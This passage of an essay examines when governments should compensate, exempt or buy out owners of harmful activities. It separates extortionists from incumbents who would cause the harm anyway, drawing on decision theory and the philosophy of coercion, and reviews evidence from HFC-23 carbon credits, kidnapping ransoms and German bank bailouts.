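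Kaplow's argument leads to a similar distinction, because the harm done by compensation depends on how likely a ban seemed. Suppose investors have plans for many plants that would each earn $10 million, and the plants' costs are spread evenly, with ten plans in every $1 million range. The table shows what happens if the government promises full compensation.

| Chance of a ban | Value of a plant without compensation ($m) | Extra plants built because of compensation | Expected loss to society ($m) |
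|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.9 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 10% | 9.0 | 10 | 5 |
| 30% | 7.0 | 30 | 45 |
| 60% | 4.0 | 60 | 180 |

When a ban is ten times as likely, the loss from overbuilding is a hundred times as large, because there are ten times as many extra plants and each wastes ten times as much on average. Compensating owners for a change that seemed very unlikely, such as the growth of a city around a remote brickyard, therefore does little to encourage overbuilding. Compensation may also be cheaper to administer than insurance in such cases, since nobody has to arrange anything unless the change happens.

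But how much investors know depends partly on how hard they look. A manufacturer that will be fully compensated if its product turns out to be dangerous has less reason to test it. A government that wants to protect innocent owners should therefore ask both whether they knew about the danger and whether they could have discovered it with reasonable effort.

Kaplow goes further for dangers that existed before the government found them, arguing that the owner may need to pay for past harm as well as bear the loss from the ban. Suppose a plant costs $8 million to build and would earn $5 million in each half of its life, with a 30 per cent chance that the government bans it halfway through. Without compensation, its expected earnings are 5 + 0.7 × 5 = $8.5 million, so an owner would build it. If the government would ban the plant because it had already done $4 million of harm, its expected value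 to society is only 8.5 − 0.3 × 4 = $7.3 million. That is less than the plant costs to build, but an owner will decide against building only if they expect to pay for the harm.

This does not apply when the harm is new. Kaplow's example is a product that interferes with a technology invented later. The product did no damage before then, so banning it from that point is enough. The brickyard is similar. On this view, its owner should not have to pay for past harm, but under Kaplow's general argument he would not be entitled to compensation either.

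Michelman considered a compromise for investments that become risky over time. A brickmaker might receive the value his land had when he should have noticed the city approaching, but nothing for what he spent afterwards. Michelman worried, though, that people would be discouraged from investing if officials could always decide later that an investor should have seen a ban coming.

### Letting existing owners continue

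Instead of paying existing owners, a government can exempt them from the new rule, which lawyers call grandfathering. Shavell (2008), in *On Optimal Legal Change, Past Behavior, and Grandfathering*, shows when this makes sense. Suppose a firm has a safety device that leaves a 7 per cent risk of a $700,000 accident. A new device would cost $20,000 and lower the risk to 5 per cent, reducing expected accident losses by only 0.02 × $700,000 = $14,000, so the firm should keep the old device. If the accident would instead cost $900,000, and a $22,000 device would lower the risk to 4 per cent, expected losses would fall by $27,000 and the firm should replace the old device. In both cases, a new firm should meet the new standard because it has no old device to keep.

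The same reasoning applies to the plant that costs $8 million to build and earns $10 million. Closing it once it exists gives up that $10 million, so a ban is worthwhile only if the plant would do more than $10 million of harm. Before anyone builds it, a ban gives up only $2 million of profit. If the harm is between $2 million and $10 million, the government should forbid new plants and let existing ones run.

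Exempting existing owners from a new law works well if the change was a surprise. If investors expect an exemption, they may hurry to build before the rule changes. They might build a plant that earns them $2 million but does $5 million of harm, leaving society $3 million worse off. Shavell replies that regulators already decide which safety devices firms must use, so the prospect of an exemption cannot distort that choice. But he accepts that it may draw more firms into the activity, which is the main concern when the activity itself is harmful.

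Shavell also rejects the argument that the law should stay stable because fear of stricter standards would discourage people from taking up an activity. Firms that meet a standard do not have to pay for the harm they still cause, so too many tend to take part. Some of the discouragement that Michelman counted as a cost may therefore be useful, at least when the new standard is sensible.

Exemptions can also last too long. Under the US Clean Air Act, power plants built before 1970 were exempt from the standards for newer ones. Shavell reported in 2008 that many were still running and caused most of the air pollution from power plants. He thought the exemption should have had a time limit or required fresh evidence, because old plants become more expensive to maintain while pollution controls improve. Kaplow notes that an exemption can leave existing firms better off than before by protecting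 them from new competitors. Compensation at least lets the government end the activity at once.

Lawmakers can also soften a rule for those it would hurt most. *The Attenuation of Legal Change* (2024), a chapter for a handbook on law and time, argues that this insures people against legal change with a negligible effect on efficiency. Softening a tax or a safety standard is easier than softening a ban on something that is dangerous even in small amounts.

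### Paying to get the law passed

Owners with political influence may be able to block a ban unless they receive something in return. In *The political economy of policy transitions*, a summary of his book *Dealing with Losers* (2014), Trebilcock argues that reformers should take this seriously. He thinks it unrealistic to expect politicians to adopt a reform as soon as economists have shown that the existing policy is wasteful. He argues that governments can often succeed if they reduce the losses through compensation, exemptions or gradual introduction, and also appeal to the public's values.

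Trebilcock's leading example is the £20 million that Parliament granted to slave owners in 1833, almost 40 per cent of the British budget at the time. Many abolitionists accepted the payment because plantation owners were strongly represented in the House of Lords. The campaign against slavery had been public for decades, so the owners could hardly claim that they had not known about the harm. Their case for compensation was weak by Michelman's standard, but they had the power to obstruct the law. Trebilcock's argument applies to any owners who may be able to stop a reform, whether or not they knew about the harm, but it gives no reason to compensate innocent owners who have no influence.

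Paying may still be worthwhile if it ends a serious harm sooner. Suppose an industry causes $50 million of harm a year and compensation would bring a ban forward by four years. Paying would then prevent $200 million of harm, compared with a loss of $45 million from overbuilding if investors had seen a 30 per cent chance of a ban. If the ban would have passed six months later without compensation, paying would prevent only $25 million of harm and would not be worth it.

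Kaplow objects that payments can buy support for bad reforms as well as good ones. If the winners could compensate every loser and still be better off, the reform would probably be good, but in practice governments may compensate only the losers with influence. Taxi owners who have paid a high price for a licence will resist opening the trade to competition, and compensation may persuade them to accept it. But Kaplow also warns that industries have more reason to lobby for a privilege if they expect compensation when they lose it.

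## Telling an extortionist from someone who would do the harm anyway

An extortionist threatens a harm that he would not otherwise choose, so that someone will pay him not to do it. A factory owner who holds up a ban until the government pays him can look very similar, but he is usually causing the harm already because it is profitable. Refusing to pay has very different results in the two cases, even though the demands may be identical.

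The test is whether the person would still cause the harm if nobody could pay them not to. A kidnapper is an extortionist because he would have little reason to take hostages if he could never collect a ransom. A poppy farmer in Nangarhar would still grow opium if nobody offered him money to stop, because traders buy it, so he is not an extortionist.

Nobody can observe what would have happened without the payment, so the payer has to rely on indirect evidence. The best evidence that someone would do the harm anyway is probably that the activity was already making money from customers before anyone discussed a buyout. Losses are weaker evidence of extortion, because people may have motives other than profit, as some AI developers do.

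### Threats, offers and the choice of baseline

Philosophers faced a similar problem in defining coercion. Robert Nozick's essay *Coercion* (1969) separates threats from offers by comparing what someone proposes with the normal and expected course of events. Roughly, a threat makes refusing worse than it would normally have been, and an offer makes agreeing better.

In one of Nozick's examples, an employer announces that the business will close if its workers vote for a union. *Coercion* (2026), a lecture handout on Nozick's essay, distinguishes several versions. If the employer would rather stay open, and commits himself to closing only to influence the vote, he is making a threat. If he would prefer to close a unionised business and only wants the workers to know, he is giving a warning. In the disputed version, he would close a unionised business anyway but announces it to influence the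 vote. A factory owner who says he will go on polluting unless the town pays him is in much the same position. He says this to get money, but he would pollute even if he kept quiet.

The "normal and expected course of events" can mean what usually happens or what morally ought to happen. Nozick imagines an owner who beats his slave every day and then proposes to skip a beating if the slave does something for him. This is an offer compared with what usually happens but a threat compared with what ought to happen, and Nozick treats it as a threat. But *Power conferring legal rules as coercive offers?* points out that he does not always use the moral baseline. When a drug supplier tells an addict that the usual $20 dose now also requires a disagreeable task, Nozick compares the proposal with the usual sale and again finds a threat. He suggested using whichever baseline the recipient of the proposal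 would prefer.

People who live near a polluting factory would prefer the baseline in which it does not harm them. On Nozick's suggestion, its owner therefore threatens them when he asks for money to stop, even if he has only ever polluted to serve his customers. That may be the right way to judge whether he is wronging them, but it does not help predict what he will do if they refuse to pay.

The usual course of events can also mislead. Suppose a gang has collected money from shopkeepers for years and burned down the shops of those who did not pay. People now expect fires, so a promise not to start one looks like an offer. But the gang would have no reason to burn shops if nobody could pay it, so it is still an extortionist by the baseline test.

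A rising price is not proof of extortion either. A second handout, also called *Coercion* (2026), explains the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's objection to Nozick's baseline. A merchant who raises his prices leaves customers worse off than before, but he is only making them a poorer offer. Likewise, an incumbent who asks for more than he did last year may be bargaining over a harm he would cause anyway.

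### What a policy of refusal can stop

If extortionists know that nobody will pay, they have no reason to make threats. Suppose that a gang demands $20,000 from each shopkeeper. Making a threat costs the gang $500, and burning the shop of someone who refuses costs it another $1,000 in effort and risk. If *p* is the chance that a shopkeeper pays, making threats and carrying them out is profitable when

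20,000*p* > 500 + 1,000(1 − *p*), which means *p* > 1,500/21,000, or about 0.07.

The refusal therefore has to be very reliable. If one shopkeeper in ten gives in, the gang still makes money, and the other nine lose their shops without ending the threats.

The same policy of refusing to pay has no effect on a factory that earns $1 million a year from its customers. The owner will run it whether or not he thinks the town would pay him to stop. Refusing saves the town money but does not reduce the pollution.

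Even with extortionists, a policy of refusing to pay is hard to keep once a threat arrives. A shopkeeper whose shop is worth $200,000 loses less by paying $20,000 than by letting it burn. The same time inconsistency leads governments to protect houses on a flood plain. Decision theorists disagree about what a rational person should do once threatened. Under causal decision theory, the shopkeeper should judge each choice only by its effects, so he should pay if that will end the matter but not if it will bring the gang back next month.

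Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defend a different answer in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017). In their example, a blackmailer has a program that will publish information costing her and her victim $1 million each unless the victim sends her $1,000. She predicts the victim's response perfectly and starts the program only if she expects to be paid, so she blackmails only people who would pay. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that the victim should choose as though the choice determined the blackmailer's prediction, and so should refuse even after receiving the demand.

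The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objected in a 2018 review that someone who is actually being blackmailed does worse by refusing. The objection is stronger outside the example, because real extortionists make mistakes and sometimes threaten people who will not pay. Those people bear the whole loss, while their refusal benefits whoever the extortionist leaves alone afterwards. Refusing has no such benefit if nobody would be left afterwards, as with some threats to humanity's survival.

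This disagreement matters much less when the payer faces a genuine incumbent. Unlike the blackmailer, who acts because she predicts that her victim will pay, the factory owner would run his factory whatever he expected the town to do. Committing in advance never to pay him therefore gives the town no protection from him, even under functional decision theory. The only reason left to commit is the effect on other people. A town could in principle refuse anyone who causes harm in the hope of payment and decide on cost alone whether to pay the rest, but everyone who wants the money will then claim to be a genuine incumbent.

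### Paying the present generation to stop polluting

The philosopher John Broome has argued for buying out genuine incumbents on a global scale. In *The Public and Private Morality of Climate Change* (2012), he compared three responses to greenhouse gas emissions. Under business as usual, the emissions continue. Under Optimum, the present generation cuts them and bears the cost. Under Compensation, it cuts them but makes up for the cost by leaving less to future generations in other ways. Broome ranks Optimum first, Compensation second, and business as usual last.

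Broome and Foley (2016), in *A World Climate Bank*, explain how future people can compensate present people even though they cannot send money back in time. In their example, smog from Windward Island blows onto Leeward Island, and the wind is too strong for the Leeward Islanders to send anything back. But the Windward Islanders regularly float gifts downwind, so they can cut their smog and keep some of the gifts as compensation, and both islands can end up better off. Similarly, governments could borrow money to compensate people who lose from a carbon tax, and later taxpayers would repay it. Future generations would inherit fewer roads and buildings but a cleaner atmosphere.

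Broome does not think emitters deserve the money. If someone unjustly hurts you every day, he says, paying her to stop may leave you better off but "does not remove the injustice". He argues for paying them because governments have refused to ask their citizens for sacrifices. In *Why Not a Carbon Tax?* (2024), he applies this argument to the owners of fossil fuel reserves, whose political power means they "can hold the world to ransom". After thirty years of failed appeals to morality, he sees buying them out as the only way to overcome their opposition.

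Most of these owners pass the baseline test, despite the word "ransom". They would sell coal and oil even if nobody had ever suggested compensating them, so refusing to pay would not remove their motive.

Stephen Gardiner replied that proposals of this kind invite people to extort money from their descendants. In *The threat of intergenerational extortion*, Gardiner (2017) argues that this threat is already present in some climate proposals, and that concern for welfare can tempt us to buy off a "climate Mafia" or even join it. He thinks an appeal to what future people are entitled to would capture only part of the problem.

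A concern for welfare could lead someone to approve paying an extortionist, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose emissions are worth 30 to the present generation and cost future people 100. Any payment between 30 and 100 in return for stopping leaves both better off. Now suppose the present generation threatens to emit more, at no benefit to itself, which would raise the cost to 150. It can then demand 120. Future people are still better off than if the threat were carried out, but they lose 20 more than if no payment had been possible. Someone who checks only that both sides gain from the deal will approve it in either case.

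Future people are also unusually easy to extort. They cannot refuse to pay or build a reputation for refusing. The present generation decides both how much it would otherwise emit and how much it will collect for stopping. Its successors could do the same to the generations after them.

Broome's proposal partly protects against this, because it would compensate owners only for the income their reserves would really have produced. Known reserves are many times larger than the world can burn without disastrous climate change, which would destroy the economy that gives the reserves their value. Owners would therefore not be compensated for much of the reserves' current market price, and companies would have less reason to look for new reserves. Broome also hopes that governments might later cancel the debt, which would turn Compensation into Optimum.

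Broome and Gardiner both regard the payment as morally tainted, but they disagree about whether that justifies risking having no agreement at all. Gardiner's warning is most persuasive against letting the present generation choose its own baseline. Governments could avoid this by measuring cuts from emissions that predate any talk of compensation. The warning is less persuasive as a reason to prefer business as usual, because that would leave future people worse off than Broome's plan would, and they have no better bargain to wait for.

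### Forests as hostages

Someone who would do the harm anyway may also behave like a hostage-taker once a buyer appears. *The market for conservation and other hostages* (Harstad 2016) models a forest owner who is tempted to cut down his trees and a buyer who would gain more from keeping them than the owner would from cutting. If the owner expects the buyer to pay soon, he leaves the trees standing, but then the buyer enjoys the forest for nothing and has no reason to pay. If the owner expects no payment, he does better to cut, and once he is about to cut, the buyer has a reason to pay again.

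In an earlier version of the paper, Harstad found that the two sides therefore act unpredictably, and the forest is at constant risk. To simplify, suppose that the timber is worth $10 million, conservation is worth $30 million to the buyer, the price is halfway between, at $20 million, and the interest rate is 5 per cent. Waiting a year costs the owner $500,000 in interest on the timber. A sale would bring him an extra $10 million, so waiting is worthwhile only if the chance of one is at least 5 per cent. Waiting a year saves the buyer $1 million in interest on the price but risks losing a $10 million gain, so she is willing to wait unless the chance of felling is above 10 per cent. When the yearly chances are exactly 5 per cent for a sale and 10 per cent for felling, neither side can do better by changing course, and felling is twice as likely as a sale.

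| Value of conservation ($m) | Price ($m) | Yearly chance of sale | Yearly chance of felling | Chance the forest survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 20 | 5% | 10% | 33% |
| 50 | 30 | 2.5% | 7.5% | 25% |
| 100 | 55 | 1.1% | 6.1% | 15% |

The more valuable the forest is to the buyer, the less likely it is to survive. A higher price makes the owner willing to wait for a smaller chance of a sale, so the buyer can wait longer to pay. Harstad's earlier version has the same result. He also found that cutting increases when several buyers are interested, and that the forest is certain to disappear if the owner sets the price and both sides are patient.

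An owner who would fell his trees at once if there were no buyer is not an extortionist by the baseline test, because the prospect of payment delays the harm. A buyer who knows that an owner prefers to keep his forest will pay him nothing, so that owner has a reason to pretend otherwise, perhaps by inviting loggers to survey the land. The buyer may then be unable to tell the two owners apart. If she refuses to pay either, only the first owner's forest will be felled.

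### A factory that expands to be paid

Someone can be an extortionist for only part of the harm he threatens, because he would do the rest anyway. Suppose a factory will earn its owner $10 million over its life and do $30 million of damage to the town around it. A second production line would do another $20 million of damage, but it would cost $6 million and earn only $4 million, so the owner has no plans to build one. Then he hears that the town has money to close factories, and says he will build the second line unless the town pays him to shut down.

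Philosophers call this mixture of threat and offer a "throffer". *Coercive Offers* sets out a test by Hillel Steiner, who compared how the other party fares if it agrees or refuses with how it would have fared without the proposal. The proposal is an offer if agreeing leaves the party better off and refusing leaves it no worse off. It is a threat if both leave the party worse off, and a throffer if agreeing leaves it better off and refusing leaves it worse off. The paper rejects these as general definitions, but they are useful for sorting the owner's demands.

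| When he asks | Town's loss if it pays ($m) | Town's loss if it refuses ($m) | Town's loss without the proposal ($m) | Steiner's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before expanding, for $12m | 12 | 50 | 30 | Throffer |
| Before expanding, for $40m | 40 | 50 | 30 | Threat |
| After expanding, for $40m | 40 | 50 | 50 | Offer |

The owner turns a threat into an offer at the same price by building the second production line before he asks for payment. Once he has spent the $6 million, running the second line earns him $4 million, so he will run it even if the town refuses to pay. To expose this, the town has to ask what he would have built if nobody had ever expected a payment, which is only one line.

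If he believed the town would refuse any deal, he would not expand, but the original line would still do $30 million of damage. Suppose the town instead offers $12 million to close the whole site and will not raise the offer for anything he adds. He accepts, because running the original line would earn him only $10 million. If he expanded first, he could make at most $14 million from running both lines, or $8 million after the cost of building. The town can therefore pay to stop the harm he would have done anyway without rewarding him for adding more, provided he believes it will not raise its offer later.

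### Imitators of genuine incumbents

Showing that an incumbent would do the harm anyway answers the complaint that the payer gave in to extortion, and it shows that refusing to pay would not have stopped him. It does not show how newcomers will respond, because that depends on what they expect to be paid. Someone who built a factory only to be bought out may still run it if nobody pays him, so a payer who considers only what the owner would do now cannot tell him from someone who built a factory to make goods.

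How much these imitators matter depends on how many there are and on what happens to those who aren't paid. Suppose fifteen genuine factories each do $30 million of damage and would close for $12 million. Closing them all costs $180 million and prevents $450 million of damage. If the government also pays every imitator $12 million before his factory does any harm, the scheme still costs less than the damage it prevents with up to twenty-two imitators. If the government can afford only fifteen payments and can't tell who is genuine, each payment to an imitator leaves one more genuine factory running, and nine such payments cancel the whole gain.

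Better screening helps only if newcomers know they will fail it. If British officials in 2002 had paid only farmers who had grown poppies for years, their neighbours might still have planted a first crop, hoping the next official would be less careful.

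## Evidence from payments that left room for new claimants

The records from Nangarhar are too sparse to show how much opium farmers planted to get the British money. Researchers have much better data on factories that earned carbon credits for destroying a waste gas, on kidnappers who collected ransoms, and on banks that expected a rescue. The recipients could carry on and claim again, so none of these payments was a buyout in the strict sense, but they show how strongly people respond when they can claim again.

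### Carbon credits for a waste gas

The Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty, let factories in developing countries earn credits for cutting greenhouse gases and sell those credits to polluters in rich countries. Each credit stood for a cut of one ton of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent in another gas, and allowed the buyer to emit that much more. This scheme, the Clean Development Mechanism, was meant mainly to encourage cleaner energy, but many of the early credits went to factories making the refrigerant HCFC-22, which earned them by destroying a byproduct called HFC-23. A ton of HFC-23 counted as 11,700 tons of carbon dioxide. Most producers in rich countries already destroyed the gas voluntarily, while those in developing countries released it into the air.

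Wara (2008), in *The CDM*, calculated what the credits were worth to a typical factory. For each kilogram of refrigerant, the factory produced about 30 grams of HFC-23 as waste. Destroying that gas cost about €0.09 and earned 0.351 credits, worth €3.51 at €10 a credit. The refrigerant itself sold for about €1.60, so a factory could earn more than twice as much from destroying its waste as from selling its product.

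Nineteen factories joined, accounting for nearly all production in the developing world. They expected to earn about 82 million credits a year, worth about €820 million at that price. Wara cites an estimate that destroying all of the developing world's HFC-23 would have cost about $31 million a year. China taxed its factories' credit revenue at 65 per cent, but Wara calculated that producing refrigerant for the credits alone would still make sense above €15 a credit.

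The mechanism's board saw the danger and admitted only factories that had operated for at least three years between 2000 and 2004. A factory's output in those years limited its credits. The board also did not count HFC-23 above 3 per cent of refrigerant output. But the scheme for HFC-23 became public in 2003, according to *The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects* (Munnings, Leard and Bento, 2016), and the baseline included output through 2004. Owners therefore had a year or more to inflate their baselines.

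Some factories may have produced more refrigerant to earn credits. Wara found that their output grew by 50 per cent during the baseline period, while analysts had predicted 33 per cent. If the factories produced all of the difference to earn credits, it made up about a ninth of their output at the end of the period. Wara accepted that public data could not show whether they were responding to credits or to demand for refrigerant.

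Wara was also suspicious of how much waste the factories made. Their reported HFC-23 averaged 2.99 per cent of refrigerant output, almost exactly the board's limit, while the American company DuPont had managed 1.3 per cent. However, Munnings and colleagues report an average of 3.2 per cent for twelve of the factories in 2002, before their owners knew about the scheme. The credits therefore seem more likely to have removed a reason to reduce waste than to have led factories to make more of it at this stage.

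Stronger evidence comes from the years after the credits began. In *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, Schneider (2011) found in the factories' own monitoring data that they produced significantly less HFC-23 when they could not claim credits for it. Some factories sharply cut or stopped refrigerant production once they could earn no more credits. Demand for refrigerant is unlikely to have risen and fallen with the limits on credits, so these changes are much harder to explain as ordinary business.

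The extra HFC-23 that a factory made and then destroyed did not warm the climate, but the credits for destroying it let someone else emit more in return for a reduction that was not real. Extra gas made during the baseline period also did direct harm, because nobody was destroying it yet.

### Whether the credits did more harm than good

Munnings and colleagues made the main attempt to measure the net effect. They studied twelve factories in China and Mexico that accounted for about 84 per cent of the HFC-23 emissions the scheme covered, and compared the credits issued to these factories with estimates of what they would have emitted without the scheme. They concluded that the credits issued for reductions that weren't real nearly equaled the real reductions that earned no credits, so the scheme had little effect on total emissions.

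The two could balance because baselines stayed fixed while the industry grew. Suppose a factory's emissions would have started at 100 units a year and risen by 10 each year, for a total of 600 over five years. If it inflates its baseline to 120 and destroys all of its gas, it receives 120 credits a year. That is 30 too many over the first two years and 30 too few over the last two, so it receives 600 credits in total for destroying 600 units.

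The inflation is still harmful. With an uninflated baseline of 100, the factory would have received 500 credits for the same work, and buyers would have been allowed to emit 100 units less. Munnings and colleagues' result is therefore compatible with a sizeable moral hazard effect that a cautious rule happened to offset.

Their estimate also depends on forecasts of what the industry would have done. The three forecasts they used range from 84,000 to 145,000 tons of HFC-23 emissions in the developing world between 2002 and 2013. The lowest assumes that factories would gradually have installed equipment to destroy HFC-23 without credits, although Munnings and colleagues knew of no factory in a developing country that had done so.

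Russia offers a clearer case of factories making waste for money, under a parallel scheme called Joint Implementation that had less international oversight. *Perverse effects of carbon markets on HFC-23 and SF6 abatement projects* (Schneider and Kollmuss, 2015) studied Russian projects that destroyed HFC-23 and another potent gas, sulphur hexafluoride. Three large projects removed safeguards from their documents in 2011 and then increased their waste gas to unprecedented levels, according to Carbon Pulse's *Three-quarters of JI offsets unlikely to have led to GHG cuts*, a news report on the research. Physics Today's *Loophole exploited in carbon-credit facilities* (2015) adds that output of the factories' main products did not rise to match. Growing demand therefore cannot explain the extra waste, and the timing suggests that the safeguards had been holding it down.

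Both schemes support the objection's third premise, that a higher return leads to more harm. But the evidence concerns existing claimants who increased their claims, and does not show that anyone built a factory to earn credits. Munnings and colleagues reject the popular belief that the Clean Development Mechanism encouraged new factories, because its rules excluded them. Investors might still have hoped the rules would change, since China was arguing that new factories should be eligible.

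Better rules could probably have prevented most of the abuse. The board could have measured output only in years before the scheme became public. It could also have set a stricter limit on waste, as Schneider proposed. The board suspended the rules in 2010 after a complaint from a campaign group now called Carbon Market Watch (2011). A later version counted HFC-23 only up to 1 per cent of refrigerant output. At €10 a credit, this version would have paid a factory €1.17 per kilogram of refrigerant, still about thirteen times Wara's estimate of the cost of destroying the gas.

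Wara pointed out that new factories, if excluded, would go on releasing their HFC-23, and analysts expected refrigerant production in developing countries to grow by about 16 per cent a year. A payer could deal with these emissions without rewarding newcomers by paying only for the equipment, because an owner would then have nothing to gain from making more waste.

### Paying kidnappers

*Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*, a review for RAND (Jenkins, 2018), found stronger evidence that paying ransom encourages kidnapping than that refusing to pay prevents it. Yet refusing ought to deter kidnappers who demand ransom, since most of them are extortionists.

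A concession can quickly set a precedent, as happened in Brazil. In September 1969 urban guerrillas kidnapped the American ambassador, and the government released 15 prisoners to free him. Guerrillas seized the Japanese consul general in early 1970, the German ambassador that June and the Swiss ambassador in December. The government released 40 prisoners for the German ambassador and 70 for the Swiss. It gave in to the kidnappers all four times, but it also arrested thousands of people, and the kidnappings declined after it had crushed the groups behind them.

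Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, tried to measure the precedent effect across many countries. They counted kidnappings of citizens from three groups of countries and used a statistical model in which the underlying rate could jump at unknown dates. They estimated that kidnappers' success in winning concessions encouraged 64 to 87 per cent more kidnappings between 2001 and 2013, depending on the group of countries, and 26 to 57 per cent more between 1978 and 2013.

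In an earlier study, *Hostage taking*, Brandt and Sandler (2009) also found that past concessions had the strongest effect on later kidnappings of any factor they considered. This study is weak as a replication because two of the three researchers are the same and the methods are similar.

The comparison between countries is less sharp than their declared policies suggest. Jenkins reports how often kidnappers won concessions for citizens of each group.

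| Hostages' nationality | Cases with concessions, 1978–2000 | Cases with concessions, 2001–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 23.1% | 10.7% |
| United Kingdom | 10.9% | 10.4% |
| European Union without the UK | 18.8% | 21.1% |
| Ten countries that reportedly make concessions | 20.2% | 23.8% |

Before 2001, kidnappers of Americans won concessions slightly more often than kidnappers of people from countries with a reputation for paying. The US government's policy against concessions never stopped families, employers or other governments from paying, and in the 1980s the government itself secretly sold arms to Iran to free hostages in Lebanon. Kidnappers there released some Americans and seized others. Even after 2001, a kidnapper could expect a concession in about one American case in ten, which may be enough to make kidnapping worthwhile.

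The strength of kidnapping groups also complicates the estimates. A group that the police cannot reach is likely to win more concessions and to kidnap more people the following year, even if the concessions do not cause the later kidnappings. Jenkins calls the results robust but thinks that other circumstances should be examined much more closely.

### What refusing achieves

Jenkins found little sign that refusing concessions had protected Americans. A database of terrorist attacks records 356 Americans kidnapped between 1970 and 2016. There were 78 in the 1970s, 66 in the 1980s and 118 in the 1990s, although President Nixon had publicly ruled out concessions in 1973. These numbers are small, and they cannot show how many Americans kidnappers would have seized under a different policy.

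Some kidnappers do not know about a no-ransom policy or do not believe it. Others do not need a ransom because they want publicity or a shield against bombing. Uruguay's government took a hard line, but guerrillas kept kidnapping people, often without making any demand.

Comparisons by nationality also seem to count against the claim that refusing ransoms deters kidnapping. Jenkins describes a 2015 study in which Seth Loertscher and Daniel Milton at West Point, the US military academy, found little evidence that jihadist groups chose victims by nationality. The think tank New America studied 1,185 Western hostages and likewise found no clear link between a country's ransom policy and how many of its citizens were kidnapped.

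These findings conflict less with the estimates of Brandt and colleagues than they appear to. If kidnappers seize whichever foreigner they can find, a French ransom raises the expected return from kidnapping an American too. Ransoms could then increase the number of victims from every country, with no difference between countries that pay and countries that refuse. One government's refusal would do little to protect its own citizens, because kidnappers would still expect other governments to pay.

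Argentina had a similar problem within its own borders. The government refused to make concessions, so guerrillas began kidnapping company executives. Companies paid, and ransom demands rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. A single kidnapping could raise $1 million, a sum that had taken guerrillas in Uruguay about thirty bank robberies.

Refusing to pay ransoms mainly harms people who are already hostages. New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* reports that Americans made up about one in five of the Western hostages taken since 2001 but 41 of the 90 whom kidnappers murdered. Loertscher and Milton found that jihadist groups killed 47 per cent of their American hostages and 12 per cent of their other Western hostages. Jenkins attributes part of this gap to the groups' hostility towards the United States.

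A rough calculation helps assess the fourth premise, that the added harm outweighs the good of ending the present harm. Suppose kidnappers would take 100 hostages if everyone refused to pay and 175 if everyone paid, an increase of 75 per cent. If they kill 12 per cent of hostages when everyone pays, 21 die. Refusing then saves lives only if fewer than 21 of the 100 hostages die. At the death rate for American hostages, 47 would die.

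In this example, paying also leads to 75 more people being held captive, and kidnappers can spend the money on weapons that kill others. The objection to ransoms is therefore stronger than it looks when only hostage deaths are counted. But even if paying leads to many more kidnappings, that alone does not show that refusing to pay is better.

Catching kidnappers appears to matter more than refusing to pay them. American families routinely pay ransoms in domestic kidnappings, often with help from the FBI, but the crime is uncommon because kidnappers are likely to go to prison. Italy and Colombia outlawed ransom payments for a time, and Jenkins saw little effect. *Ransom Kidnapping* (2019), a reference chapter on the economics of the crime, concludes, however, that making it harder for families to pay reduces kidnapping, but may have unintended effects on how many hostages die and how long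 kidnappers hold them.

A government can arrest a kidnapper after paying the ransom, but it cannot imprison the owner of a lawful business for accepting a buyout.

### Banks that expect a rescue

Researchers can study the anticipation effect directly in bank rescues. A bank that expects to be rescued has less reason to avoid risky loans. But every rescued bank was already in trouble, so simply comparing rescued banks with others would make rescues look harmful even if nobody had expected them.

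In *Bank Bailouts and Moral Hazard*, Dam and Koetter (2012) dealt with this problem by looking for factors that made a rescue more or less likely but had no direct effect on a bank's risk. They studied German banks between 1995 and 2006, using official records of those that could not have survived without support. Most of these received capital from insurance funds run by their own associations, and the others merged with healthier banks. The working paper, *Bank bailouts, interventions, and moral hazard* (Dam and Koetter, 2011), covers 3,517 banks and explains the method in detail.

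Dam and Koetter first estimated each bank's chance of a rescue if it got into trouble. They used the bank's finances and local conditions, along with political and regulatory differences between regions. For example, rescues were less likely during state elections. They then estimated how that expected chance affected the bank's risk of getting into trouble:

chance of trouble = Φ(*γπ* + *κX*)

Here *π* is the expected chance of a rescue, and *X* stands for the bank's finances and local conditions. The standard function Φ turns the total into a probability. A positive *γ* means banks take more risk when they expect a rescue.

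In the published version, an increase in the expected chance of a rescue from one standard deviation below average to one above raised the chance of trouble from 6.6 to 9.4 per cent. In the working paper, a similar increase raised it from 6.2 to 9.9 per cent. Banks with better prospects of a rescue also had more bad loans, but their core capital did not differ significantly.

The method works only if the political factors have no separate effect on risk. Bian, Haselmann and colleagues (2020) offer some support for this in *The Political Economy of Decentralization*. They found that German savings banks were no more likely to get into trouble at one point in the electoral cycle than another, but local politicians were 30 per cent less likely to rescue them in the year before an election. How often a state's banks had been rescued before is a less convincing factor, because some regions may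 have had persistently weaker banks. Dam and Koetter also had to assume that every rescued bank would otherwise have disappeared.

Their results let readers compare the added risk with what the rescues prevented. The table applies the published figures to 1,000 banks, using the working paper's range of expected rescues, about 38 to 89 per cent.

| Chance of rescue if in trouble | Banks in trouble | Banks rescued | Banks that disappear |
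|---|---|---|---|
| 38% | 66 | 25 | 41 |
| 89% | 94 | 84 | 10 |
| 89%, if banks did not respond | 66 | 59 | 7 |

The more generous policy leads to 28 more banks in trouble, but 31 fewer disappear. Moral hazard makes the policy much more expensive, since the funds rescue 84 banks instead of 59, but it cancels only a small part of the benefit. That benefit may have been modest, because the banks that disappeared merged with healthier ones rather than collapsing. Dam and Koetter did not estimate what a disappearance cost the public.

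*The Impact of Public Guarantees on Bank Risk Taking* also supports the finding that guarantees encourage risk. German savings banks took less risk after they lost their public guarantees, while the yields on a comparison group's bonds did not change. This evidence is useful because it does not rely on predicting who would receive a rescue.

In the working paper, Dam and Koetter also found that supervisory measures aimed directly at a bank's managers, such as dismissing them, reduced moral hazard. Penalties reduced it less, and warnings and restrictions on business did not reduce it. A manager who expects to lose his job has less reason to take risks in the hope of a rescue, even if the bank survives.

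Who pays for a rescue may also affect the conditions attached to it. *The political economy of bank bailouts*, an earlier version of the study by Bian and colleagues, found that banks rescued by local politicians restructured less and performed considerably worse than those supported by a state-level association.

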